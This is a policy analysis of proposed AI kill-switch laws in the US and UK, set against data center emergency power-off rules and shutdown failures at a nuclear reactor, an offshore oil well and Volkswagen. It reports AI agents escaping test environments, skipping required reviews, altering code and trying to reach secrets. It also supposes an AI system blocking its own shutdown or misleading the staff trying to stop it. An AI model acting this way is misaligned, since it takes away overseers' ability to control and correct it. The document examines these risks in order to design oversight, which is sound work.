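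Events during structured testing do not count, so companies can provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without filing a report each time. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies. The exclusion probably ends when an agent escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," and a developer could argue that an escape was part of a test. Adding a sentence to the bill would settle whether the exclusion covers escapes.

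A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails, but the company can still go to a federal appeals court. The operator must also preserve operating records. Opening every breaker at once would lose any records the machines had not yet saved, so an operator with a few minutes to spare would do better to halt the software and save the records before cutting the power.

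After the company confirms that it has carried out the order, the Secretary must verify this by audit, inspection or other means. The bill requires no earlier check and no drills. The Secretary could subpoena test records, but a company that has run no tests would have none. The government might therefore not learn that a company can't shut its system down until it has ordered a shutdown. Outsiders would know even less, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit.

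### Fines and the 30-day grace period

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the hypothetical cluster earns about $4.3 million a day, so its operator would lose much more by defying an emergency order than by stopping. Stopping 280,000 accelerators would lose a company roughly as much revenue as the larger fine. A company that had to stop more than that could lose less by defying the order, and the government would then have to rely on another clause, which lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for relief.

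The smaller fine looks large enough to make companies prepare. After 25 days, it would exceed the $50 million cost of the shutdown system in the earlier example. It could also build up unnoticed. If a halt command stopped working in January and nobody tried it until an emergency 150 days later, the Secretary could argue for a fine of $300 million.

A grace period in the US House of Representatives bill weakens that threat. It covers trivial violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery, so it would not protect a company that refused to build a shutdown system. But a failed relay or a halt command that hangs is presumably a technical defect, and equipment faults are an obvious way for a shutdown to fail. The grace period applies to the whole section, including the part on emergency orders. If a faulty controller kept a cluster running for three weeks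 after an order, the operator could argue that it had committed no violation. Because the 30 days start at discovery, an operator could also put off the deadline indefinitely by not looking for faults.

An outcome-based rule would also need some tolerance, since no equipment works every time. But it could limit how often a shutdown may fail in tests and how long a repair may take, and allow no tolerance once an order has gone out.

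Adam Thierer, a critic of kill-switch legislation, has warned of a "false baseline of safety." This is a fair objection to requiring a shutdown capability that nobody tests. A company could truthfully report that it has one, and the public might be reassured, even though no one had ever timed a shutdown. The objection is weaker against an outcome-based rule with regular trials, because a trial can expose a bad system.

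Neither chamber of Congress has made much progress. In the Senate, Rand Paul's objection blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, 2026. That month, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described the AI Kill Switch Act as still in the very early stages.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposal starts from a government power to order a shutdown and adds duties so that data centers can obey. Its supporters tried to attach it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centers. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the bill's thresholds at 1 megawatt of computing load for a standalone data center and 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner. An operator would have to split a 100-megawatt cluster among more than 100 buildings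 to stay below the lower threshold. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centers.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the powers in the House of Commons as new clause 12, or NC12, with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. Under UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), regulations could allow the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to direct the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in one. Any such regulations would also have to impose four types of requirement on the data center's operator:

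| Requirement | Form | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Possess or install the technical infrastructure needed to comply | Capability | Which equipment, how fast, how reliable |
| Provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State | Prescriptive | The type of channel, and how soon someone must answer |
| Hold regular exercises to ensure that the operator can receive a direction safely and carry it out | Prescriptive, with a result attached | How often, and whether any machines have to stop |
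| Report the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting | Management-based | Who decides that the steps are good enough |

The infrastructure requirement resembles a prescriptive rule, and Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it as a duty to install equipment. But the equipment only has to be "necessary for compliance," so the operator could choose a software command, a set of breakers or both. NC12 leaves officials almost entirely free to make the duty prescriptive or outcome-based when they write the regulations.

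The other three requirements have no counterpart in the American bill. Secure channels matter because an AI system or human attacker that had broken into a company's email could intercept a shutdown order or forge one. Without authentication, attackers could use the shutdown system to stop a data center that was running safely. The restart condition prevents an operator from stopping for an hour and then restarting the system with the same flaw.

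The exercises are the most useful of the three for verification. Staff could satisfy a weak version of the requirement by talking through a shutdown, though the reference to carrying out a direction suggests something more realistic. Stopping the whole hypothetical cluster for an hour would cost its operator $180,000 in revenue at $3 per accelerator-hour, and stopping one of its 40 power pods would cost $4,500. Both figures exclude the time needed to restart. Even the smaller exercise would test most of the steps between the minister's message and the equipment in the hall.

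NC12 also requires the Secretary of State to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities can use their existing powers to help data centers comply. This could matter because planning authorities review data centers before construction, when shutdown equipment, or space for it, is cheapest to include.

If the British Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to break them, regulations could permit officials to close the premises or turn off the systems. The minister would have to explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act offers a right of appeal but no compensation, so the company would bear the cost of a mistaken order.

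### Where the British wording falls short

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the case for NC12. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked on the clause with Sobel and emphasizes that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. But the definition appears only in a list of subjects that the Secretary of State must cover in a report every six months, and it triggers neither a duty nor a shutdown.

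ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also argues that the powers would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. NC12 doesn't clearly provide for that. An emergency exists only if an AI system has already contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer network, and the breach poses a catastrophic risk. The system's provider must also have made it available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. An unreleased model doesn't meet that last condition, although operators of data centers used for training would still have to install the equipment and hold the exercises.

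The House of Lords version partly fixes this by extending the definition of an emergency to any AI system "operating from data centres," which would include an unreleased model. The government would still have to wait until the system had helped to compromise a network. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed this version in committee (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

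The Lords version places the four requirements on both data center operators and AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. This suits rented machines better, because the operator and the customer each control part of a shutdown. If the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example had enough users, both it and the operator it rents from would have duties. NC12 would bind only the operator, and the AI Kill Switch Act would probably bind neither.

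Both versions make it a crime to break the regulations. NC12 sets no penalty, while the Lords version allows up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The threat of prison could influence even managers who expect to leave before a disaster, because the offense is failing to prepare, which a manager can commit without a disaster happening. But the duty is vague, and a manager who could go to prison for lacking the "necessary" infrastructure has a strong claim to know in advance what is necessary. The regulations would have to supply either a list of equipment or a measurable target.

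The Lords text also contains a drafting error. It inserts the penalties as a new subsection but does not update the references that follow, so the requirement to give written notice refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one that lets officials close buildings. Parliament's drafters would presumably have caught this before enactment.

### Prior approval and recognized standards

Baroness Kidron proposed a more demanding clause in the same UK Parliament list. Providers of certain AI products would have to show that their products cannot cross specified "red lines," including evading human oversight or shutdown. The AI Security Institute, a government body, would have to approve each product before its release in Britain.

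This clause is close to an outcome-based requirement, since it sets a result and leaves the method open. It also requires the check before an emergency, whereas the American bill requires it afterwards. Compliance is hard to measure because no test can show that a model will never evade a shutdown under any conditions. The clause refers to "a given level of confidence" but doesn't specify the level, so the institute would have to choose it, and a very strict choice would amount to a ban. It is also unclear which products the clause would cover. Kidron submitted a separate amendment to find out whether the bill's category of digital services includes chatbots at all.

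Lord Clement-Jones proposed a different way to make vague duties easier to meet. Under his amendment, a company that followed a recognized security standard would be presumed to have complied with the matching legal duty, though a regulator with good reason could overturn the presumption. The Secretary of State would review the list of standards at least every three years. For shutdown duties, the presumption could work like an approved design, giving small operators a clear method while leaving large ones free to use another. But the standards named in the amendment deal with information security, so someone would first have to write a standard for stopping a cluster.

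### Why the government refused

The Commons debated NC12 and many other amendments on June 16, 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, on digital sovereignty, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with foreign authorities. MPs did not vote on NC12, and the bill went to the Lords without it.

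The government rejected the Lords version on September 11. A spokesperson told reporters that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The spokesperson also said companies are responsible for developing their products safely. Officials were considering further measures against the most serious risks but wanted them to be proportionate.

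The point about other countries is correct for a model that runs in Virginia and serves users in London, but it doesn't answer the case for being able to stop a system that is attacking hospitals from a data center in Britain. Sobel had relied on that distinction in the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), where he argued that the government can regulate data centers because they are in Britain. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the emergency powers were a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem, because Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology companies.

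The government's better argument rests on powers already in the bill. When the Lords first debated it, the minister said the Secretary of State could direct regulated companies whenever national security was at risk, for instance to remove an intruder from a network. Westminster Brief reports that the minister called these powers "essential last-resort levers." Lord Clement-Jones maintained that the government lacked a clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown. Even if the powers do cover a shutdown, the operator still needs a working way to carry it out. The amendment's infrastructure, channels and exercises would have provided one, and the government could have accepted those duties without creating a new power.

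In October the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. The clause, which was in the bill when MPs debated it again in late November, allows the government to gather information about incidents in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer.

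That exchange comes from *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard, who considers the clause far too weak. HelmGuard monitored its own AI agents and found them skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defenses stopped it. Because the attempt caused no incident, the bill would not have required HelmGuard to report it. Miller sells security products and has an interest in stricter rules, but the bill does leave this gap. A regulator would want to know about such near misses when setting a sensible stopping time or deciding which equipment to require.

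The government has made broader commitments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30 that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and called on other nations to agree, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Like the capability requirements, this principle sets a goal but no way to measure whether it has been met. To apply it to a data center, officials would still have to decide who must be able to stop which machines, and how quickly.

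## The emergency power-off button in computer rooms

Computer rooms in the United States have for decades had a prescribed physical shutoff, the emergency power-off control (EPO). It is usually a large red button near the door that cuts electricity to the room's computers, including power from their backup batteries. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code contains the rule. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body, revises the code every three years, and states and cities adopt it into law.

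The button dates back to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, which started in a computer room run by an Air Force statistical agency. Fueled by magnetic tape, the fire burned for more than five hours. There were no sprinklers. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) puts the damage at $30 million, while Donelan (2007), in *History of the EPO (Emergency Power Off)*, cites $6.9 million. Richard Schlosser, a data center designer who spent a week in a library tracing the rule, told TechTarget that Congress asked the NFPA for rules to protect computer rooms, and that the rules it produced included a kill switch.

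Donelan adds that IBM recommended the switch to protect property. A later message to the same mailing list, NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, explains that IBM wanted to wire its mainframes in ways the ordinary code didn't allow, and the button was part of what it agreed to in exchange. Both accounts are recollections by network engineers, but Article 645 still works as a similar exchange.

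The usual justification for the button today is firefighter safety. Shutting off a building's main supply removes the risk of electrocution in most of the building. In the computer room, however, the UPS keeps the equipment live while the crew is carrying a water hose, as EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) points out. The wiring adds to the hazard, because Article 645 lets operators run flexible conduit and unsecured cables through the space under a raised floor, which often carries cooling air. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) describes the button as a requirement operators accept in exchange for that flexibility.

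### What the control must cut

Article 645 requires an "approved means" of disconnecting the equipment, which means one that the local authority accepts, usually a building inspector or fire marshal. It covers more than the computers:

| Part of the room | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Electronic equipment | Disconnect all of it, in the whole room or in a designated zone |
| Dedicated heating, cooling and ventilation | Disconnect it, and close the dampers that stop fire and smoke from spreading |
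| UPS units in the room | Disconnect their circuits, and separate the battery from its load |
| Backup sources of up to 750 volt-amperes | Exempt |
| Lighting, and the feeders to power distribution units | May stay on |

The battery clause exempts only sources limited to 750 volt-amperes, which is too little to run even one accelerator in the hypothetical cluster, at 1.67 kilowatts each. Batteries that supply a whole AI rack are far above that limit, so a button that left them connected would probably violate the code. The sample rule in the first section, which required a switch on the UPS output, did not cover those batteries. Article 645 avoids this gap because it lists what must lose power and lets the designer choose the breakers. This makes it partly outcome-based, though it sets no time limit or reliability figure.

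According to EC&M's *The 2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, the button signals a relay, which opens a breaker that may be in another room. The button itself rarely interrupts the main current. An inspector who sees a button on the wall has therefore not checked the relay or the breaker.

*NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, quotes older editions of the code as requiring the control to be "readily accessible at the principal exit doors." Since 2011, operators have been able to put it anywhere the local authority approves, as long as authorized staff and emergency responders can reach it during a fire. A security office that is always staffed would qualify. The code also allows operators to protect the control against accidental use.

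A companion standard, NFPA 75, covers fire protection for computer equipment. Its 2013 edition required the power to shut off automatically when a gas fire-suppression system discharged, unless the operator's risk analysis showed a need for continuous power. Losing power could endanger the public at hospitals and emergency services, for example, according to EC&M. NFPA 75 has legal force only where a local government adopts it.

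### How operators can avoid the button

Article 645 applies only to operators who want its relaxed wiring rules. In return, they must meet six conditions: the disconnect, separate or dampered ventilation, safety-listed equipment, restricted access, fire-resistant walls, and no unrelated electrical equipment in the room. An operator who wires the room under the code's ordinary chapters doesn't need the button. Mission Critical notes that data centers with overhead cables or no raised floor probably don't need Article 645, so a new AI hall built that way could lawfully have no EPO.

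Before 2011, Article 645 began with "shall apply provided all of the following conditions are met," and many people took this to cover any room full of computers. The 2011 edition replaced "shall apply" with permissive wording, but the confusion continued. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 admits to wrongly enforcing the EPO rule for years. Designers argued, but none pointed out that their wiring made the button optional. In another post, *NEC 645.10*, the same official calls the rule one of the most ignored in the code. Inspectors have evidently both enforced the rule where it didn't apply and failed to enforce it where it did. A prescriptive rule is easy to verify only if everyone knows which sites it covers. A shutdown law could define its coverage more simply than Article 645 does, for instance with a threshold in megawatts.

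Wiring a computer room differently may not avoid the need for a disconnect everywhere. *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations, part of the state's workplace safety rules, separately requires one in computer rooms, with an exception.

The 2011 edition also created an exception for "critical operations data systems," which must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The business continuity category could cover almost any commercial data center, although the local authority has to agree. The operator can omit the button if it has an approved procedure for cutting power and airflow, qualified staff always available to advise emergency crews, smoke detection, suitable fire suppression, and cables of specified types under the floor. The exception replaces a prescribed control with planning, staffing and other prescribed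 equipment.

Data center managers had campaigned for the change. Large companies had already pressed the NFPA without success. In 2007, members of AFCOM, an association of data center managers, began working with the Uptime Institute, which advises on reliability. They argued that accidental shutdowns were devastating for businesses and sometimes a threat to life. Fire officials regarded the button as a lifesaving measure, and Schlosser told TechTarget that it was "a big deal for them to relinquish that control." The campaigners won them over by offering substitutes, such as a trained supervisor on duty around the clock or a control in a locked room that firefighters could enter. The proposal cleared its final round of objections in June 2010. TechTarget expected local governments to take another one to three years to adopt it.

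The exception has changed little since. In its January 2024 draft for the 2026 edition, the NFPA (2024) code panel kept all five conditions and updated the permitted cable types, because the code had recently added a new class of cable. The panel revised the exception again in October, and the only reason it gave was to correct section references, according to the NFPA (2024) record of second revisions. Elsewhere in the article, the panel accommodated the test equipment that quantum computers need. It also kept the option to avoid Article 645 by using ordinary wiring, in a renumbered section.

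### What is known about accidental stops

EC&M's article on the 2011 changes reports that the disconnect had disrupted data centers almost ten times as often as it had been used legitimately. The common causes of these disruptions were human error, faulty wiring, sabotage and short circuits during maintenance. The article attributes the figure to AFCOM, the Uptime Institute and other industry studies but gives no counts, dates or number of sites. AFCOM and Uptime were campaigning against the rule, and one of the article's two authors worked for Schneider Electric, which sells backup power equipment. Donelan also believed that accidental activations were a problem but acknowledged having no hard data.

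Even if the ratio is right, an operator can't use it to work out how often to expect an accidental stop. Ten accidental stops and one legitimate use among 1,000 rooms over a decade would give the same ratio as 1,000 accidental stops and 100 legitimate uses. On average, a room would have an accidental stop once in 1,000 years in the first case and once in ten years in the second. A regulator would need this rate, not just the ratio, to decide whether a shutdown switch was worth its risks.

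TechTarget describes the experience of Tom Roberts, who managed data centers for Trinity, a healthcare company, and was on AFCOM's board. On Easter Sunday in 2003, an accidental EPO activation cut power to Trinity's new data center just as clinical applications were going live. The local fire authority then let Roberts bypass the system, so that the buttons would do nothing unless staff enabled them. But the building's plans had omitted a loop around the EPO circuit, so the bypass did not work, and there was a second accidental stop in 2008.

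The hidden loop caused an unwanted shutdown, but a similar error could just as easily prevent a shutdown that operators need. Trinity's staff believed for years that they had disabled the buttons. The staff of an AI cluster could believe for just as long that their shutdown switch worked, and might discover the error only in an emergency. A drawing is weak evidence for either belief, and a trial in which the breakers actually open is much better.

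Accidental stops also give operators a reason to disable the power-off equipment. In a proposal submitted to the NFPA (2026) for the next edition of NFPA 75, David Greenwald of Sandia National Laboratories writes that downtime could cost several million dollars a day. The hypothetical cluster has revenue of about $4.3 million a day, so an accidental stop of 12 hours, including the restart, would cost about $2.2 million.

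The shutdown system in the earlier example was worth $50 million more to the public than it cost, so it would still be worth having after more than 20 accidental stops. But it saved a firm with $10 billion in assets only $5 million in expected losses, less than the cost of three accidental stops. The firm would have a financial reason to bypass a switch that the public would want it to keep. Trinity asked the fire authority first, but a shutdown rule should not assume that every operator will. The rule would have to treat an unreported bypass as a violation and limit how long an approved one may last.

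### Why an AI shutdown needs a different control

An EPO button usually covers one room. The hypothetical cluster fills seven halls under the Argonne plan, so the old wording would require 14 buttons if each hall had two exits. Pressing one by mistake would stop about 8,600 accelerators, and probably also a training job that depended on all seven halls. But deliberately stopping the whole cluster would take at least seven presses. An AI shutdown needs a control that is harder to set off by accident and can stop every hall at once.

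Some of the button's faults arise because a stranger must be able to use it in a smoke-filled building. Trained staff would normally carry out an AI shutdown when ordered to. If they had ten minutes, they could unlock a cabinet and get a second person's confirmation, which would prevent most careless mistakes and make sabotage harder. They could also leave on the cooling, which an EPO shuts off, and save operating records before cutting the power. These precautions would make less sense if staff had only a few seconds.

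The exception for critical operations is a poor model for AI. It works for fires because the operator and the firefighters both want the fire out. An operator ordered to shut down an AI system may think the government is mistaken, and will lose revenue by obeying. Its staff may also be relying on false information from the system they are supposed to stop. A written procedure and a person on duty are useful, but they are a weak substitute for equipment that officials have seen working.

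Unlike a fire, an AI system might also tamper with the controls. A simple circuit from a button to a breaker, with no network connection, would be difficult for the system to disable remotely. If the circuit ran through building management software, the system might be able to block the signal. Fire standards have only begun to address this kind of problem. The NFPA's cybersecurity advisers have proposed that operators consider the security of their power and heat management systems when they assess fire risk, because an attacker could use those systems to start a fire or make one worse.

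Firefighters can treat a room as safe once its equipment has no power. But an emergency power-off button, like any other way of cutting power, does not affect copies of a model in other buildings.

### Flexibility and its critics

NFPA 75 lets operators choose between prescriptive requirements and an approach based on their own fire risk assessment. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection contractor, wants the next edition to make the prescriptive requirements the default and allow departures only after a detailed assessment has been approved. Kaiser thinks these assessments are often done poorly and reports never having worked on a data center project where anyone discussed one. Kaiser's company installs fire equipment and so has an interest in rules that require it, but the complaint raises a serious concern about management-based shutdown rules, because an operator might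 depart from a prescribed design without doing the analysis that was supposed to justify it.

Prescriptive requirements can fall behind the technology they cover. Kelly Nicolello of the testing company UL Solutions told the NFPA that "industry is moving faster than the codes" and asked it to look urgently at data centers that distribute power at 800 volts DC. The 2011 electrical code defined information technology equipment as equipment rated at 600 volts AC or less. The limit is now 1,000 volts, which covers the new 800-volt systems but may not cover the higher voltages that Nicolello thinks could follow.

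## Stop rules and performance rules in four other industries

Emergency power-off buttons are notorious for stopping computers that should have kept running. Nuclear reactors and offshore oil wells also need equipment that can stop them, and in two well-known cases that equipment failed to stop a process when it should have. Volkswagen's diesel cars and New Zealand's leaking houses came under outcome-based rules, which failed in both cases because regulators could not tell whether anyone was meeting the target.

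### The reactor that did not shut down

Engineers call a rapid reactor shutdown a scram. In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. Power reaches the magnets through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods and stops the chain reaction.

American rules at first described the qualities a reactor shutdown system needed without naming its parts. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* required the system to start automatically, survive any single failure, allow testing while the reactor ran, and go to a safe state if it lost power. The system also needed an "extremely high probability" of working, but the commission gave no figure. It acknowledged that it had not finished developing requirements for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables duplicate parts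 at once.

A consultant had warned about common causes in 1969, according to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors nuclear safety. In 1973 the commission set a numerical objective that a failed scram should have serious off-site consequences less than once in 10 million years of reactor operation. Nobody had a way to measure compliance, and regulators and industry spent the rest of the decade arguing over whether reactors met the objective. Estimates of the risk ranged from well below the objective to 10,000 times above it.

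On February 25, 1983, the water in a steam generator ran low while operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The protection system signaled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, the manual command worked because it reached two release mechanisms in each breaker, while the automatic signal reached only one.

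The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. Staff found the first failure on February 26, when they reexamined a computer printout, according to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983). Both breakers had worked properly on February 20, so that successful stop was good evidence of their condition for less than two days.

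The main cause was wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. After a failure elsewhere in 1973, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended cleaning and inspecting the breakers every six months, but the plant had done no preventive maintenance on them since their installation. Staff did service the breakers in January 1983, but the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it got no quality review. Dircks also lists as a possible contributor that the breakers were used more often than their designers intended. Regular testing can wear out a breaker as well as reveal its faults.

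The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to that time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the changes the agency ordered at other plants. Plants with the vulnerable design had to connect the automatic signal to the second release mechanism as well. All plants had to test the separate mechanisms independently and test shutdown equipment after maintenance before relying on it again.

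### The 1984 rule and the choice of named equipment

The NRC had already been considering a rule on failed scrams, and it had published three drafts in 1981. The NRC's *Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) Events* (1984) records how 37 of the 40 public comments divided among the options:

| Option | Form | Comments in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Show by analysis that pressure, fuel damage and radioactive releases would stay within limits | Outcome-based | 1 |
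| Run a reliability program and install some specified equipment | Management-based and prescriptive | 6 |
| Install equipment listed for each manufacturer's reactors | Prescriptive | 11 |
| Issue no rule | None | 19 |

The industry preferred a list of specific equipment, although companies usually praise outcome-based rules for the freedom they give. Salem's owner was among those who favored the list, a year before the plant's breakers failed. Most commenters thought the cost of proving compliance with the outcome-based draft was too open-ended. Even the draft's only supporter, a private citizen, would have preferred specific equipment.

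The final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, mostly took the prescriptive approach:

| Reactor type | Required in addition to the ordinary shutdown system |
|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors | Separate equipment to start the backup water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine |
| Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | A separate scram system as well |
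| Boiling water reactors | A separate way to trigger the rods, a system that injects neutron-absorbing boron, and an automatic stop for the recirculation pumps |

The NRC chose the equipment by comparing each item's cost with how much it would reduce risk. Automatic boron injection would have cut the risk at existing boiling water reactors by a factor of about seven, but would have cost about $24 million per plant. The NRC required it only in new plants and plants that already had it.

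The NRC never required a separate scram system for Westinghouse reactors, including Salem's. It considered the requirement but dropped it in December 1984. The NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, explains that these reactors can generally tolerate a failed scram better than other pressurized water reactors.

The eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* describes the boron system in terms of 86 gallons a minute of a particular solution, but it lets an operator use another flow rate or concentration if the effect is "at least equivalent." This equivalence clause works well because physicists can calculate how strongly a given amount of boron slows a reactor. A clause that allowed any switch "as safe as" a prescribed one would be harder to apply to an AI cluster unless the drafters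 said how to compare the two.

The lesson about common causes also applies to the hypothetical cluster. It has 160 UPS modules under the Argonne plan, and the operator would probably buy all the output breakers from one supplier and have one team maintain them. Buying from two suppliers might not help much. The NRC warned that breakers from different manufacturers were not different enough to count as a separate way of cutting power to the rods.

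A cluster's shutdown is more likely to fail than a reactor's. Suppose each breaker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open, and the failures are independent. A reactor like Salem's needs only one of two breakers to open, so its shutdown fails once in a million attempts. The cluster needs all 160 to open, and the chance that at least one stays closed is about 15 percent. One closed breaker could leave about 375 accelerators running, more than enough to run the model. Keeping the chance of a failed shutdown below 1 percent would require each breaker to fail less than once in 16,000 attempts.

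A second way to stop the accelerators is therefore more valuable than a slightly better breaker. If the operator also disconnected the grid and blocked the generators, the accelerators behind a stuck breaker would stop when their batteries ran out, after about five minutes at full load.

Reactors are also easier to make fail-safe than data centers. A reactor's control rods drop when the magnets holding them lose power, whereas a data center that loses grid power switches to batteries and generators. An operator could install breakers that open whenever they lose a control signal, but a cut wire would then stop the cluster, and accidental stops give operators a reason to bypass the breakers.

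### The blowout preventer at Macondo

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well. If oil or gas surges up the well, the crew closes the valves around the drill pipe. As a last resort, a pair of blades called a blind shear ram cuts the pipe and seals the well. Before 2010, US rules required at least one blind shear ram on a seabed stack. The operator had to show that the ram could cut the pipe at the highest expected pressure, and had to pressure-test the stack about every two weeks.

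The rule was partly prescriptive and partly outcome-based, but regulators enforced the outcome-based part weakly. The federal engineer who approved BP's drilling permit for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico later testified that he had not asked for proof that the ram could cut the pipe.

Two earlier studies had found problems with the equipment. In 2002, West Engineering Services studied shear rams on new rigs for the offshore regulator and found that only three of six could shear the pipe once it allowed for operating conditions. In 2009, the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs had lost control of a well and used the blowout preventer. The preventer had brought the well under control in six of them. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 77 percent, but even 17 percent is poor for a last line of defense.

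On April 20, 2010, gas surged up the Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well, which leaked for 87 days. Det Norske Veritas examined the recovered equipment for the US government and concluded that the drill pipe had buckled and moved off center. Part of the pipe was outside the reach of the ram's blades, and the trapped steel kept the ram from closing fully.

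The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2014 that the pipe had probably buckled within minutes of the blowout. The preventer had two control units, either of which could operate the ram, but both had wiring faults. One fault had drained a battery and disabled its unit. In the other unit, a second dead battery happened to cancel out the bad wiring, so the board thinks the ram did close on the night of the explosion. Earlier investigators thought it closed more than a day later, when underwater robots triggered it. In both accounts, the ram closed but didn't seal the well.

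The routine tests could not have revealed the main problem, because a pressure test shows that a closed ram holds pressure, but not that it can cut a bent pipe while oil and gas flow past. A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2011 that engineers had neither designed nor tested the preventer for the conditions it probably faced.

The offshore regulator issued an interim safety rule in October 2010 and made it final in 2012. Among other things, operators had to get independent verification that their shear rams could cut the pipe. The main revisions since then are:

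| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Two shear rams on seabed stacks, equipment to center the pipe before cutting, a full inspection every five years, and checks by organizations the government had approved |
| 2019 | Independent checkers chosen by the operator in place of government-approved ones, and the option of testing every 21 days for some operators |
| 2023 | A preventer able to close and seal the well at all times, up to the largest surge in the well's design, and failure reports sent directly to the government |

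The second shear ram is a prescriptive requirement, and the duty to seal the well is outcome-based. Using both kinds of rule makes sense because a duplicate ram is easy to inspect but could fail for the same reason as the first. The 2016 rule came six years after the blowout and gave operators until 2021 to install the second ram and until 2023 to add equipment to center the pipe. That timetable would be too slow for AI, because a cluster built in the year of an accident might be obsolete before the rule took full effect.

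The regulator also changed in July 2026, when the Interior Department merged the two bureaus that manage offshore energy. Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed important reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

The Det Norske Veritas failure rate should not carry over to AI clusters, because opening an electrical breaker is routine, while cutting steel pipe under a mile of water is extremely difficult. The more useful lesson is that an emergency can change what the equipment has to stop. A shutdown trial in a half-empty hall, with the management software working normally, resembles a pressure test on an undamaged well. A better trial would run the accelerators at full load, include any batteries in the racks, and disconnect the management network first. It should also test each control channel with the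 other turned off, because one working channel can hide a fault in its backup.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

The US limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was outcome-based. A car could emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile over its useful life, and manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit. They measured emissions by running the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The law also banned "defeat devices," which were designs that weakened the emission controls in normal driving.

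Volkswagen's software for cheating the test was in diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 to 2015 model years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the software tracked signs of a test, such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured the gap in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads:

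| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below it, except on some hilly routes |

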